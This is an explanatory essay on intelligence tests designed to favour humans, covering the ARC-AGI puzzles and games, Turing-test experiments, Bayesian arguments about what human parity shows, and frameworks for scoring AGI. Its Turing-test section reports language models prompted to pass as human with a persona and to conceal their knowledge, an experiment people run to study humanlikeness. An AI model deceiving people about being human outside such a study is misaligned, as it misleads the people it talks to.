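# Intelligence tests built to favour humans, and what it would mean for AI to match people on them

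## What a human-favouring intelligence test is

A human-favouring intelligence test is a test of machine intelligence whose tasks, conditions or scoring are designed to give people an advantage over machines. Its makers look for problems that an ordinary person can solve without training but that are hard for computer programs, and then compare the programs' results with those of people who took the same test. The main example is the ARC-AGI series (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence), which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now runs. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose name for a machine with the all-round ability of a person. *ARC-AGI Series*, the foundation's online introduction to the tests, uses the phrase "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI" for the principle behind them.

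In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that anyone can compare different systems on it. An example is a thousand school arithmetic problems, scored by the share answered correctly. A score alone means little to an outsider, since 60% could be poor or excellent. Test makers therefore often give the same tasks to people and compare the machine's score with the human result, which is called the human baseline. If a class of twelve-year-olds gets 80% of the arithmetic right, 80% can serve as the baseline, and a program that scores at least 80% has reached parity with the class.

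Matching humans on a test always means matching a particular group of humans. The program in the example matches twelve-year-olds, which doesn't show that it matches accountants. The choice of group also matters for ARC-AGI-2, the second test in the series, which more than 400 people took. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said in *AI’s Achilles Heel*, a July 2025 interview in Scientific American, that the average person scored 66%, while the pooled answers of five to ten people included the right answer to every question. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of work on the series by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), put the average at 60%. A machine that scored 70% would beat the average participant on either figure but fall well short of the pooled group.

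### Hard tasks and general ability

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match, but it could not play draughts. Deep Blue had narrow ability, which is skill at one kind of task that does not carry over to others. General ability is the capacity to do, or learn to do, many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. An ordinary person has it, and can take up chess one year and a foreign language the next. Kamradt draws the same contrast when he says that the programs that win at chess and Go "can't go and learn English".

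People expected more from chess because a person who plays at master level learned to do so with the same brain that learns everything else, so their skill is at least some evidence of an ability to learn. A program may acquire its skill differently. IBM's engineers, advised by grandmasters, wrote knowledge of the game into Deep Blue, and its special chips let it examine some 200 million positions a second. The match showed the engineers' general ability. ARC Prize argues that developers can raise a system's skill if they have unlimited built-in knowledge or training data to give it, and that its score then doesn't show how it would cope with something they had not prepared it for.

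Later game programs needed less help. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, used one learning procedure to learn chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The procedure was more general than earlier ones, but each trained copy played only one game and needed millions of practice games to learn it.

Today's large language models learn from vast quantities of text, can write code or sit exams in dozens of subjects, and are plainly not narrow in the way Deep Blue was. But perhaps they do well in so many subjects because their training covered them, in which case their breadth would be a poor guide to how they handle a task unlike anything in the training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the third test in the series, takes this view, holding that the models' reasoning is tied to their knowledge of the domain and that human reasoning is not. The foundation has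 a test to promote, and psychologists might well dispute the claim about humans, but this view explains what the tests are for.

People are also bad at judging what machines will find difficult. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could get computers to adult level at draughts or intelligence-test questions with comparatively little trouble, but could hardly give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that because our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, we do both effortlessly without knowing how, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels laborious. A programmer can write down the rules of chess but not how people recognise a cup. In *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, the blogger jyesawtellrickson makes a similar point about the games in the third ARC-AGI test, where much of what makes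 them challenging "happens automatically in our brains". Moravec was describing the machines of the 1980s, and programs have since become very good at recognising everyday objects. His observation is a reason to expect gaps between what people and machines find difficult, but it is a poor guide to where those gaps are.

A human-favouring test makes use of such gaps. Suppose that people and programs watch two hands of a card game that somebody invented that morning, and then have to join in. Most adults would muddle through. A program that kept up with them would have done so on ground that suits people, and a store of openings or past exam papers would have been little use to it. The makers could tilt the test further through its conditions, by giving nobody any instructions, or through its scoring, by marking a program down when it needs more turns than a person did. (Alan Turing's proposal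 of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, leaned the same way.)

The ARC-AGI tests favour humans mostly through their tasks, which rely on what psychologists call core knowledge: basic notions that people acquire very early, such as objects, simple geometry, small numbers and agents with goals. ARC Prize presents this restriction as a matter of fairness, since neither humans nor AI need English or school learning. This is a little at odds with a slogan about tasks that are hard for AI. I think the two are compatible only because they concern different steps. Each puzzle requires the same knowledge from everyone, and the makers favour humans when they choose which puzzles to set.

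### A grid puzzle

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in 2019 alongside his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, is a collection of about 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids, each with its own rule. The puzzles contain no words and start with worked examples, usually three to five. Each example pairs an input grid with an output grid, and the grids have at most 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the inputs into the outputs, then apply it to a new input.

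One real puzzle, which Vahdati and colleagues reproduce, has only two examples. The input grids contain straight red lines, and the output grids have cyan diamonds around those lines. Someone who compares the grids soon notices that each line runs through the middle of its diamond and that the cyan on one side mirrors the cyan on the other. The rule is therefore to draw a cyan diamond around every red line, using the line as a mirror axis. The test grid has red lines in a new arrangement and no diamonds, and the answer is the same grid with the diamonds added.

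The solver has two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is correct. The solver must therefore recognise that the puzzle involves diamonds and also work out from two examples how far a diamond should reach. Endless rules fit both examples, including one that draws diamonds only on grids identical to those two. People reject such rules without noticing that they have considered them, and much of their advantage on the test probably comes from this ability. Solving this puzzle gives them almost no help with the next, which might be about counting or filling holes.

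ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but requires longer chains of reasoning, with rules that apply in several steps or change with the context. As a result, the average task takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 after a preview in summer 2025, replaces the puzzles with short turn-based games whose rules and aim the player must discover by playing. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the 2025 competition, describes this as the first major change of format since 2019. Each game, which the foundation calls an environment, is a series of levels, the first of which is deliberately easy and serves as a tutorial. The games have four-character codes instead of names, because a name might reveal how a game works.

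In the environment LS20, a first-time player sees a square of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, with some shapes on it. The controls in any ARC-AGI-3 game are drawn from five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. The game does nothing between the player's turns, so quick reflexes don't help. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes the format, nobody tells the player what the objects represent, how the inputs affect them or what completes a level. ARC Prize's page for one of the preview games puts it this way, "You need to play the game to discover controls, rules, and goal."

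The player presses a key and looks to see what has changed. According to jyesawtellrickson's account of the preview version, LS20 is a game of finding a path. The player has to match the colour, shape and rotation of a target square and reach it before running out of energy. A newcomer has to discover all of this, including that energy exists and that rotation matters. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a 1 in 355 chance of winning even the easy first level by pressing keys at random.

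Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, paid volunteers to play the 25 public games while thinking aloud, and analysed 144 completed games from 64 players. The players had practised the controls on a separate game, but the instructions for the real ones read, "The goal of each game is unknown." In one game, BP35, pressing left moves the player one cell if the way is clear, clicking a green support removes it, and gravity can pull upwards. One BP35 player took an object for a teleporting pipe like those in Mario games, tried it, and gave up the idea when it did not behave like one. In LF52, a player clicked repeatedly without seeing how to move things along a set of tracks, then discovered that the arrow keys did it. In TU93, a player guessed correctly that a green spot was the goal before reaching it.

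The games seem to take people considerable effort. Completed games averaged about 950 actions. Liu and colleagues counted 79 occasions on which players said they did not understand a rule and had no explanation to offer, and 57 on which they could not yet tell what a level required. When players acted at least partly to gather information, they were testing a definite guess 49% of the time and trying something to see what would happen another 41% of the time. The games are "easy for humans" in the sense that people with no special knowledge can find their way through, often after a lot of fumbling. The recordings don't show how many people succeed, because the researchers kept only games that players had finished.

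A machine sees the same screens as a human player and isn't told the goal either. To beat ARC-AGI-3 by the foundation's standard, a system must use actions at least as efficiently as the human baseline, averaged over all the games the foundation keeps private, the first time it encounters them. That was a distant prospect when the test came out, but it no longer is. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with a different set-up, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people may come to date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. The foundation replied that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

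There are two incompatible views of what a machine's score on a human-favouring test shows, and the score alone cannot settle the disagreement. Part of the disagreement is about how to build the test so that a machine cannot score highly without general ability. The rest is about what people learn about a machine if it matches them on a soundly built test designed to favour them.

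## Why tilt a test towards humans

Testing machines on tasks that suit people is an old idea. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a parlour game. In the original game, a man tries to pass for a woman in typed messages, while a woman tries to help the interrogator tell them apart. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the later standard version, known as the Turing test, the interrogator converses with one person and one machine and has to pick out the person.

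Turing knew that this was hardly an even contest. He granted that a critic might think "the odds are weighted too heavily against the machine", since a man who pretended to be a machine would do very badly too. His slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. A machine might think well but in a way quite unlike a person's, and lose for that reason. Turing called this a very strong objection, and answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine managed to play the game well anyway. (In one of his sample dialogues the player takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gets an answer that is 100 too low, which is the kind of slip a machine might have to fake.)

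The same reasoning applies in chess when one player gives odds by starting without a knight. If she still draws, she is probably at least as good as her opponent. If she loses, she may still be the better player, because the missing knight could have decided the game.

### The argument and its premises

Applied to a human-favouring test, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

- The test gives people an advantage.
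- The machine nevertheless scores at least as well as a stated group of people.
- No narrow route, such as practice on near-copies of the tasks, explains the score.
- Therefore the machine's ability on tasks of this kind is probably at least as high as the group's.

Simple algebra shows how the premises fit together. Let *h* be the group's real ability at this kind of task and *m* the machine's, on the same scale. The people score *h* + *t*, where *t* is what the tilt adds, and the machine scores *m* + *s*, where *s* is what it gains from narrow routes. If the machine at least matches the people, then *m* + *s* ≥ *h* + *t*, so *m* ≥ *h* + (*t* − *s*). If *s* is zero, the machine is better than the group by at least the size of the tilt. If *s* is larger than *t*, the machine may be weaker than the people it matched. Nobody can read *t* or *s* off a results table, and real abilities may not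 add up this neatly, but a tilt is useful because it leaves some room for error about narrow routes.

Most objections to a claim of parity attack one of the premises. Critics who point out that machines never tire, or can calculate far more than a person, deny that the test favours people. Those who say that the volunteers were bored, or were the wrong people to compare with, dispute the parity. Those who complain about leaked questions dispute the premise about narrow routes. A critic may instead accept all the premises and still doubt that the tasks have much to do with intelligence. That doubt does not refute the argument, because the conclusion covers only tasks of the same kind, but it does prevent any further inference to general ability.

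### A machine passes the Turing test

For decades the argument was hypothetical, because no machine played Turing's game well. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) describe what they consider the first pass, in experiments they first made public in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator messaged a person and a program on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the person being questioned. They analysed 1,023 games.

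The programs were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a rule-following chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA was included to check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation. The plain instructions told a model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and added some background such as recent news. A longer "persona" version also told the model to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows the share of games in which interrogators took the program for the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

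| Program | With the persona | Without the persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tried | 21% |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% |

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran the test again with fifteen-minute conversations and 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they gave the persona to its successor, GPT-5. Interrogators picked GPT-5 over the real person in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

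Jones and Bergen count a program as passing if its result is not significantly below 50%. This rule is lenient when there are few games, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. Prolific participants chose GPT-4.5 without its persona as the human in only 32 of 76 games, or 42%, but that was still statistically compatible with guessing. The undergraduates did better and could tell it from a person. GPT-4.5 with the persona would pass under a stricter rule too, because interrogators in both groups chose it over the real person significantly more than half the time.

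GPT-4.5 matched people on the numbers. It is less clear whether the test favoured people. The volunteers had the advantage of being human, but only the model had been given a character to play and told how to seem human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the volunteers might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act as an introverted nineteen-year-old and use slang. A test designed to favour people can still give the machine a practical advantage that its makers hadn't thought much about.

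The persona also raises the question of whether a model could pass the test with a narrow set of abilities. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts and seven models, because it worked best with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, so people had done part of the work of finding out what convinces an interrogator. In UC San Diego's news release, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves what that takes. He and Jones answer the criticism that the persona relies on superficial tricks by saying that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that a model with none would fail for trivial reasons such as admitting to being an AI. They add that a program has to seem more human than a real person in about half its games, and that slang alone could not achieve this. Their reply is partly fair, since ELIZA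 had instructions too and still did badly. But if interrogators judge mainly by style, a fluent model with the right style could do well with few other abilities.

Style seems to have mattered a great deal. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most common kind of reason they gave for a verdict, at 27%, was the way the other party wrote. Verdicts tended to be right when an interrogator judged someone human for *not* knowing something, so a model has to avoid showing much of its knowledge to pass. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test is now best understood as a measure of humanlikeness. Turing may have expected intelligence to be the main obstacle to seeming human, but it no longer is for current models.

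Critics have read less into a pass. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) had already called the Turing test a red herring because it leaves the measuring to unreliable judges who have no clear definition of intelligence. The 23% for ELIZA gives this view some support, although many of the people ELIZA fooled thought it was human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude or sarcastic. A commenter on *Large language models pass the Turing test*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the result, thought it was too early to say that AI had passed. Even if we accept the pass in full, it shows only that the models can take a person's place in a short typed conversation. This ability has some practical importance, but it falls well short of what Turing hoped the game would reveal.

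### What parity is worth in numbers

When an AI system matches people on a test, how strongly that suggests general ability depends mostly on how often narrow systems can do the same. Suppose, as a simplification, that 20 of 100 new AI systems have general ability and the other 80 are narrow. If each general system has an 80% chance of matching people and each narrow one has a 50% chance, we would expect 16 general systems and 40 narrow ones to do so. If we know only that a system has matched people, the probability that it is general is therefore 16 in 56, or 29%, which is little higher than the 20% we started with.

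A good human-favouring test makes narrow systems much less likely to match people. If their chance of doing so falls to 5%, only four of them succeed, and 16 of the 20 successful systems are general.

| Chance that a narrow system reaches parity | General systems at parity | Narrow systems at parity | Probability that a system at parity is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 40 | 29% |
| 20% | 16 | 16 | 50% |
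| 5% | 16 | 4 | 80% |

The calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. With these starting figures it reduces to 0.2 / (0.2 + *q*), where *q* is the narrow system's chance of parity. That chance can change even when the test and its tilt stay the same. Developers who train a system on thousands of practice tasks resembling the real ones may raise *q* from 5% to 20%, which lowers the resulting probability from 80% to 50%. An observer who doesn't know about the training will then be far too confident.

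The starting figure also matters. A sceptic who thinks that only 5 systems in 100 are general would, after the same result on the best of these tests, put the chance that this system is general at 46%, compared with the first observer's 80%. Two people can therefore agree about the score, the tilt and the chance of a narrow route, and still disagree about how likely the system is to be general.

Tilting a test towards humans makes it better evidence of general ability only if the tilt lowers narrow systems' chances of parity by a larger proportion than general systems' chances. Suppose the rules required handwritten answers, and this halved every program's chance of parity. Eight general systems and two narrow ones would then succeed, instead of 16 and 4, and the probability that a successful system is general would stay at 80%.

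### Where the tilt comes from

Test makers can favour people in several ways, and a single test may combine them. One is to build the tasks from knowledge that people already have, as Chollet did with core knowledge in the ARC puzzles. A program must get that knowledge from its developers or its training. A general system that lacked it would struggle too, so building tasks this way can penalise the systems the test is supposed to find.

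Test makers can also keep only the tasks that people pass. Chollet had three people with high IQs attempt the original ARC tasks separately and reports that each task was solved by at least one of them. This kind of filter removes puzzles that are impossible or hopelessly obscure. It also removes tasks on which people would have done badly, which favours people in any later comparison with AI. A separate filter removes tasks that AI systems can already do. The two are easy to confuse because a maker may apply both, but their effects are quite different.

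The interface can matter as much as the tasks. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a paper on contests between people and game-playing programs, gives the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar beat two professionals in private matches when it could see the whole map at once, except for the parts the game hides from every player. DeepMind then required it to move a camera around as human players do, and it lost a live match to one of the same professionals. One match proves little, but it suggests that results may depend on how the player sees the game. The original interface favoured the machine, whereas a screen of coloured shapes designed for human eyes would usually favour people.

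Finally, scoring can tilt a test towards humans. If a program's score on each task is capped at what a competent person would earn, brilliant play on one game cannot make up for failure on another. A program that finishes nine games in half the moves a person needs, but never finishes the tenth, scores lower than a person who finishes all ten. Turing's game goes further, because superhuman arithmetic earns nothing and would probably lose the machine the round.

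These sources serve different purposes. Capping the credit for superhuman play penalises systems that are very good at a few things and very bad at others, so it should lower a narrow system's chance of parity more than a general one's. An awkward interface, like the rule about handwriting, may hold back every program. Anyone using a test as evidence of general ability therefore has to check which kind of system each source penalises.

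### Why a low score shows little

A heavy tilt makes failure much less informative, because more systems with general ability fail. Take the hundred systems again, and suppose that the test is now so unfavourable to machines that only four of the 20 general systems reach parity, along with one of the 80 narrow ones. A system that reaches parity is still 80% likely to be general, since four of the five successful systems are. But 16 of the 95 systems that fall short are general too, so failure lowers the probability that a system is general only from 20% to 17%. With the milder tilt in the last row of the table above, failure would have lowered it to 5%.

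Choosing tasks because AI fails them distorts the comparison further. Suppose a person and a program each solve 700 of 1,000 assorted problems, and success for one has no bearing on success for the other. They will both solve about 490 problems and both fail about 90, and each will solve about 210 that the other fails. A test built from the 210 that only the person solved would give the person 100% and the program zero, while a test built from the 210 that only the program solved would reverse those scores. Either test would hide the fact that the two did equally well on the full set.

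When test makers keep only the tasks that an AI fails, its first score is bound to be low, however capable it is, because they have thrown out the tasks that would have raised it. The AI can also appear to improve early on when it hasn't. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting any given question right. The makers try it once on 1,000 questions and keep the 500 or so that it failed. Its score on the new test is therefore zero, but if it takes the test again, it will get about half the questions right without having improved. Screening with several models and repeated attempts reduces this effect, but a low first score followed by a quick rise is still partly a result of how the tasks were chosen.

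Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025, selects its questions in this way but is not a human-favouring test. Specialists submitted difficult questions from their own subjects, and the makers considered only those that leading language models had failed, so the first published scores were under 10%. Most people would also score close to zero. One sample question, for example, requires a translation from an inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient script that hardly anyone can read. A machine that does well on the exam may know a great deal, but it has not overcome an advantage that ordinary people had.

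A test built to favour humans needs evidence that people find its tasks easy and that machines fail them. With both, the first low machine scores show that there was a gap on the chosen tasks, but they exaggerate its size because the makers picked tasks that machines failed. We would learn more if a machine that the makers did not use to choose the tasks later closed the gap on tasks its developers had not seen.

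### Whether a contest can be fair

Deliberately favouring one side is hard to reconcile with the aims of François Chollet, who designed ARC and wanted a fair comparison between humans and machines. In his view, both should be able to learn the same tasks and reach the level of skill at which they are compared, and they should start with similar knowledge. The more intelligent side is then the one that needs less experience to reach that level. He also warned that a test's hidden assumptions can give humans or machines an unfair advantage, and asked test makers to list all the prior knowledge their tasks require.

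Canaan and colleagues argue that no contest of this kind can be completely fair, because making the two sides equal in every way would require building something essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human with a lifetime of human experiences. They list seven ways the players may differ: what they perceive, which actions they can take, how much they have practised, what knowledge others have compiled for them, how much computing power they have, whether nerves and fatigue affect them, and how much common sense they bring. Computing power usually favours the machine, while common sense tends to favour people, who can guess at first sight that a coin is worth collecting and that fire is best avoided.

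They also show that trying to make the contest fair leads to absurd results. A chess program consults stored openings and works through possible continuations, so perhaps its human opponent should have reference tables and spare boards. If we kept adding aids like these, the person would end up with a copy of the program, and the program would be playing itself. One could instead forbid the machine any method that seems unfair. But a determined critic can describe every method a computer uses as mere calculation, and after enough bans no victory by a machine would count.

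This is a convincing case against complete fairness, and parts of Chollet's paper support it. He concedes that scientists don't know exactly what knowledge people are born with, and that ARC may not capture it correctly. His puzzles give everyone the same few examples, which equalises experience of the puzzles but not what each side learned beforehand. He also admits that nobody had yet established whether success on ARC predicts success at anything else.

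But the two papers agree more than their headline claims suggest. Canaan and colleagues deny that success in any single game can establish human-level intelligence. Chollet also thinks that no single skill can, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. Canaan and colleagues also see some value in contests between people and machines. They observe that after a program reaches a milestone, researchers often make it depend less on human expertise, fast reactions or enormous amounts of practice.

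The argument for a tilted test doesn't require complete fairness. We need to know only which side the differences favour overall, just as chess spectators need to know only that a knight is worth something. The list drawn up by Canaan and colleagues is still a problem for the argument, because some differences favour people and others favour machines. In ARC-AGI-3, common sense about objects helps people, and the turn-based format cancels the machine's faster reactions. But a game can go on long enough for a person to get bored or lose track, and a program does not get bored. Deciding whether the test favours people overall therefore takes a judgement about how these differences add up.

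Chollet's conditions help with that judgement, even if no test can fully meet them. A test maker who has listed the knowledge the tasks require and fixed how many examples everyone receives can at least say whom each remaining difference helps. The maker can then remove the machine's advantages where they bear on the task and leave the human ones. Earlier experience is the hardest difference to settle this way, because nobody knows how to weigh thirty years of living among solid objects against training on a large part of everything people have written.

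## Measuring general ability as breadth

The most direct way to find out whether a system can do many different things is to test it on many of them and combine the results. Psychologists have tested people this way for more than a century, and their findings explain why even a short test can reveal a good deal about a person.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at rotating shapes in their head. Psychologists measure such links with correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that one set doesn't help predict the other. Spearman's finding is called the positive manifold,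 because nearly every pair of mental tests has a correlation above zero.

Factor analysis is a family of methods for summarising a table of correlations with a few underlying quantities. In a simple version, the analyst adds up each person's test scores, weighting the tests so that the sum captures as much as possible of the differences between people. This sum is the general factor, or *g*. If ten tests all correlate with one another at *r*, *g* captures (1 + 9*r*)/10 of the variance, the usual measure of how widely scores differ. That is 10% if the tests are unrelated and 55% if *r* is 0.5. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60% as typical for people.

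With a correlation of 0.5, people in about the top 2% on one test will on average be at the edge of the top 16% on the other, though individual scores vary widely. Whole sets of tests agree more closely than single tests do. Krakauer cites research in which separately designed sets produced general factors that correlated above 0.95, and other work linking *g* to schooling, job performance and health. An employer can therefore use an hour of puzzles to learn something about skills that the puzzles didn't test.

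Psychologists still argue about what *g* is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy behind performance on every test. His critic Godfrey Thomson pointed out that the positive manifold would also appear if each test drew on many small skills and any two tests shared some of them. Later critics think that abilities help one another develop, as when reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. If either explanation is right, *g* summarises performance across tests but does not cause it.

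Whatever explains it, the positive manifold is a pattern in how people differ from one another, not a property of any one person, and machines need not differ in the same ways. A pocket calculator would get full marks for arithmetic and zero for vocabulary. If a psychologist pooled the scores of a thousand calculators and a thousand people, the correlation between arithmetic and vocabulary would almost certainly turn negative. It is therefore safer to test each of a machine's abilities separately than to infer one from another.

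### Ten abilities and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It defines AGI as an AI with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. This theory grew out of decades of factor analysis and arranges human abilities in three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and built their ten from the rest. They wanted to measure the mind rather than sensors or limbs, although they kept sight and hearing.

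Each ability is worth ten points, so that 100 stands for AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
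| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities. GPT-5 scored zero on only one, keeping a lasting memory of what it learned in use, but it also scored zero on several parts of other abilities. These parts included avoiding invented facts, visual reasoning, and what Hendrycks and colleagues call adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback on one's guesses. Both models are now old, so the zeros may no longer apply to systems such as GPT-6 Astra.

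Adaptation is perhaps the closest item on the list to playing an ARC-AGI-3 game, and it is worth one point in 100, the same as simple reaction time. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC-AGI challenge under on-the-spot reasoning, so matching people on every ARC test could earn a machine at most ten points. They concede that their equal weights are one choice among many. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but gives half of its generality score to sensorimotor ability. A program with no body but otherwise perfect abilities could score 100 on the first scheme and only 50 on the second.

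*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the theory from its application to AI. Psychologists developed the theory for people and had no stake in whether any AI would pass, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues chose the adapted tests, weights and pass mark. Evidence for the theory doesn't extend to those choices.

There is also some doubt about who the well-educated adult is. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 represents someone highly proficient in everything tested, so many graduates would fall short. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, criticise earlier attempts to measure AGI for lacking robust comparisons with people. Their framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, has its own ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs such as speech, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition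 (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would give private tasks for each faculty to both the system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions. They would then report the percentage of the sample that the system beat on each faculty.

So far this is a plan. The published profiles describe imaginary systems, and there are few good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In the company's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outsiders to build the missing tests in a contest on Kaggle, a data-science website.

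One of the imaginary systems beats the human median on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues describe it as matching at least half of the sample, which understates its performance. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. Requiring a machine to reach the median on every faculty would therefore set a standard that most of the sample would fail.

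### Combining the scores

If a system scores 100 on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, its arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 90. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero, and so is its lowest score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) treats all three as members of one family. The family's formula raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*th root of that average. With *p* = 1 this gives the arithmetic mean, and with *p* = −1 the harmonic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches zero, and the lowest score as *p* falls without limit.

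| Scores on ten abilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Nine at 100, one at 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 | 10 |
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice between them depends on how far one ability can compensate for another. With the arithmetic mean, ten extra points for knowledge always make up for ten lost on memory. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so a system that loses half its memory score has to double another score to make up for it, and nothing makes up for a zero. With the lowest score, only progress on the weakest ability raises the overall score.

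Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn against relying on it, since a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia. They describe how developers work around such weaknesses, for instance by putting a whole set of documents into a model's input because it cannot store them, or by letting it search the web because its recall is unreliable. They regard these workarounds as brittle and expensive, and think they fail when a job needs weeks of accumulated experience. But people with poor memories get by with notebooks, so some substitution between abilities is possible, and a rule that forbids it altogether is too strict.

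Fourati's answer is to average the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. His version of GPT-5's scores has an arithmetic mean of 58 and a geometric mean of 16, and his combined measure comes to 24. As GPT-5 had a zero, its geometric mean should really be zero too. Fourati avoids this by replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks, and the result depends heavily on that figure. With a floor of 1% instead, the same profile would have a geometric mean of about 39. (He also compares newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but on 17 ordinary benchmarks, so those results do not update the table of ten abilities.)

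Strict rules also cause a problem when applied to people. A deaf person would lose most of the points for auditory processing, and a blind person would get almost none for visual processing. Under the geometric mean or the lowest score, either person might score near zero, yet nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. A strict rule is reasonable only for abilities that a general system needs, and somebody has to decide which those are before looking at the scores.

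Both Hendrycks and colleagues and the DeepMind team recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. This preserves the detail but leaves open how to combine the scores into a judgement of parity. Requiring a system to match people on every ability is the strictest rule, because it judges the system by its lowest score.

### A general factor across AI models

If AI models that did well on one kind of test tended to do well on others, as people do, a few tests might be enough after all. Several researchers have looked for a general factor by treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one that explained about 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models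 on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. All three figures are higher than the 40 to 60% found in people. An earlier analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), favoured several factors over a single one, but it covered only 29 models.

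A large general factor can appear even if models have no general ability. Suppose arithmetic and vocabulary depend on entirely separate parts of a model, and both parts improve when developers build bigger models. If size accounts for 70% of the variance on each of ten tests, and nothing else connects them, every pair of tests will correlate at 0.7 and the general factor will capture 73% of the total variance. Training data could have the same effect. A model trained on more of the internet will answer more chemistry and history questions correctly, even if neither kind of knowledge helps with the other.

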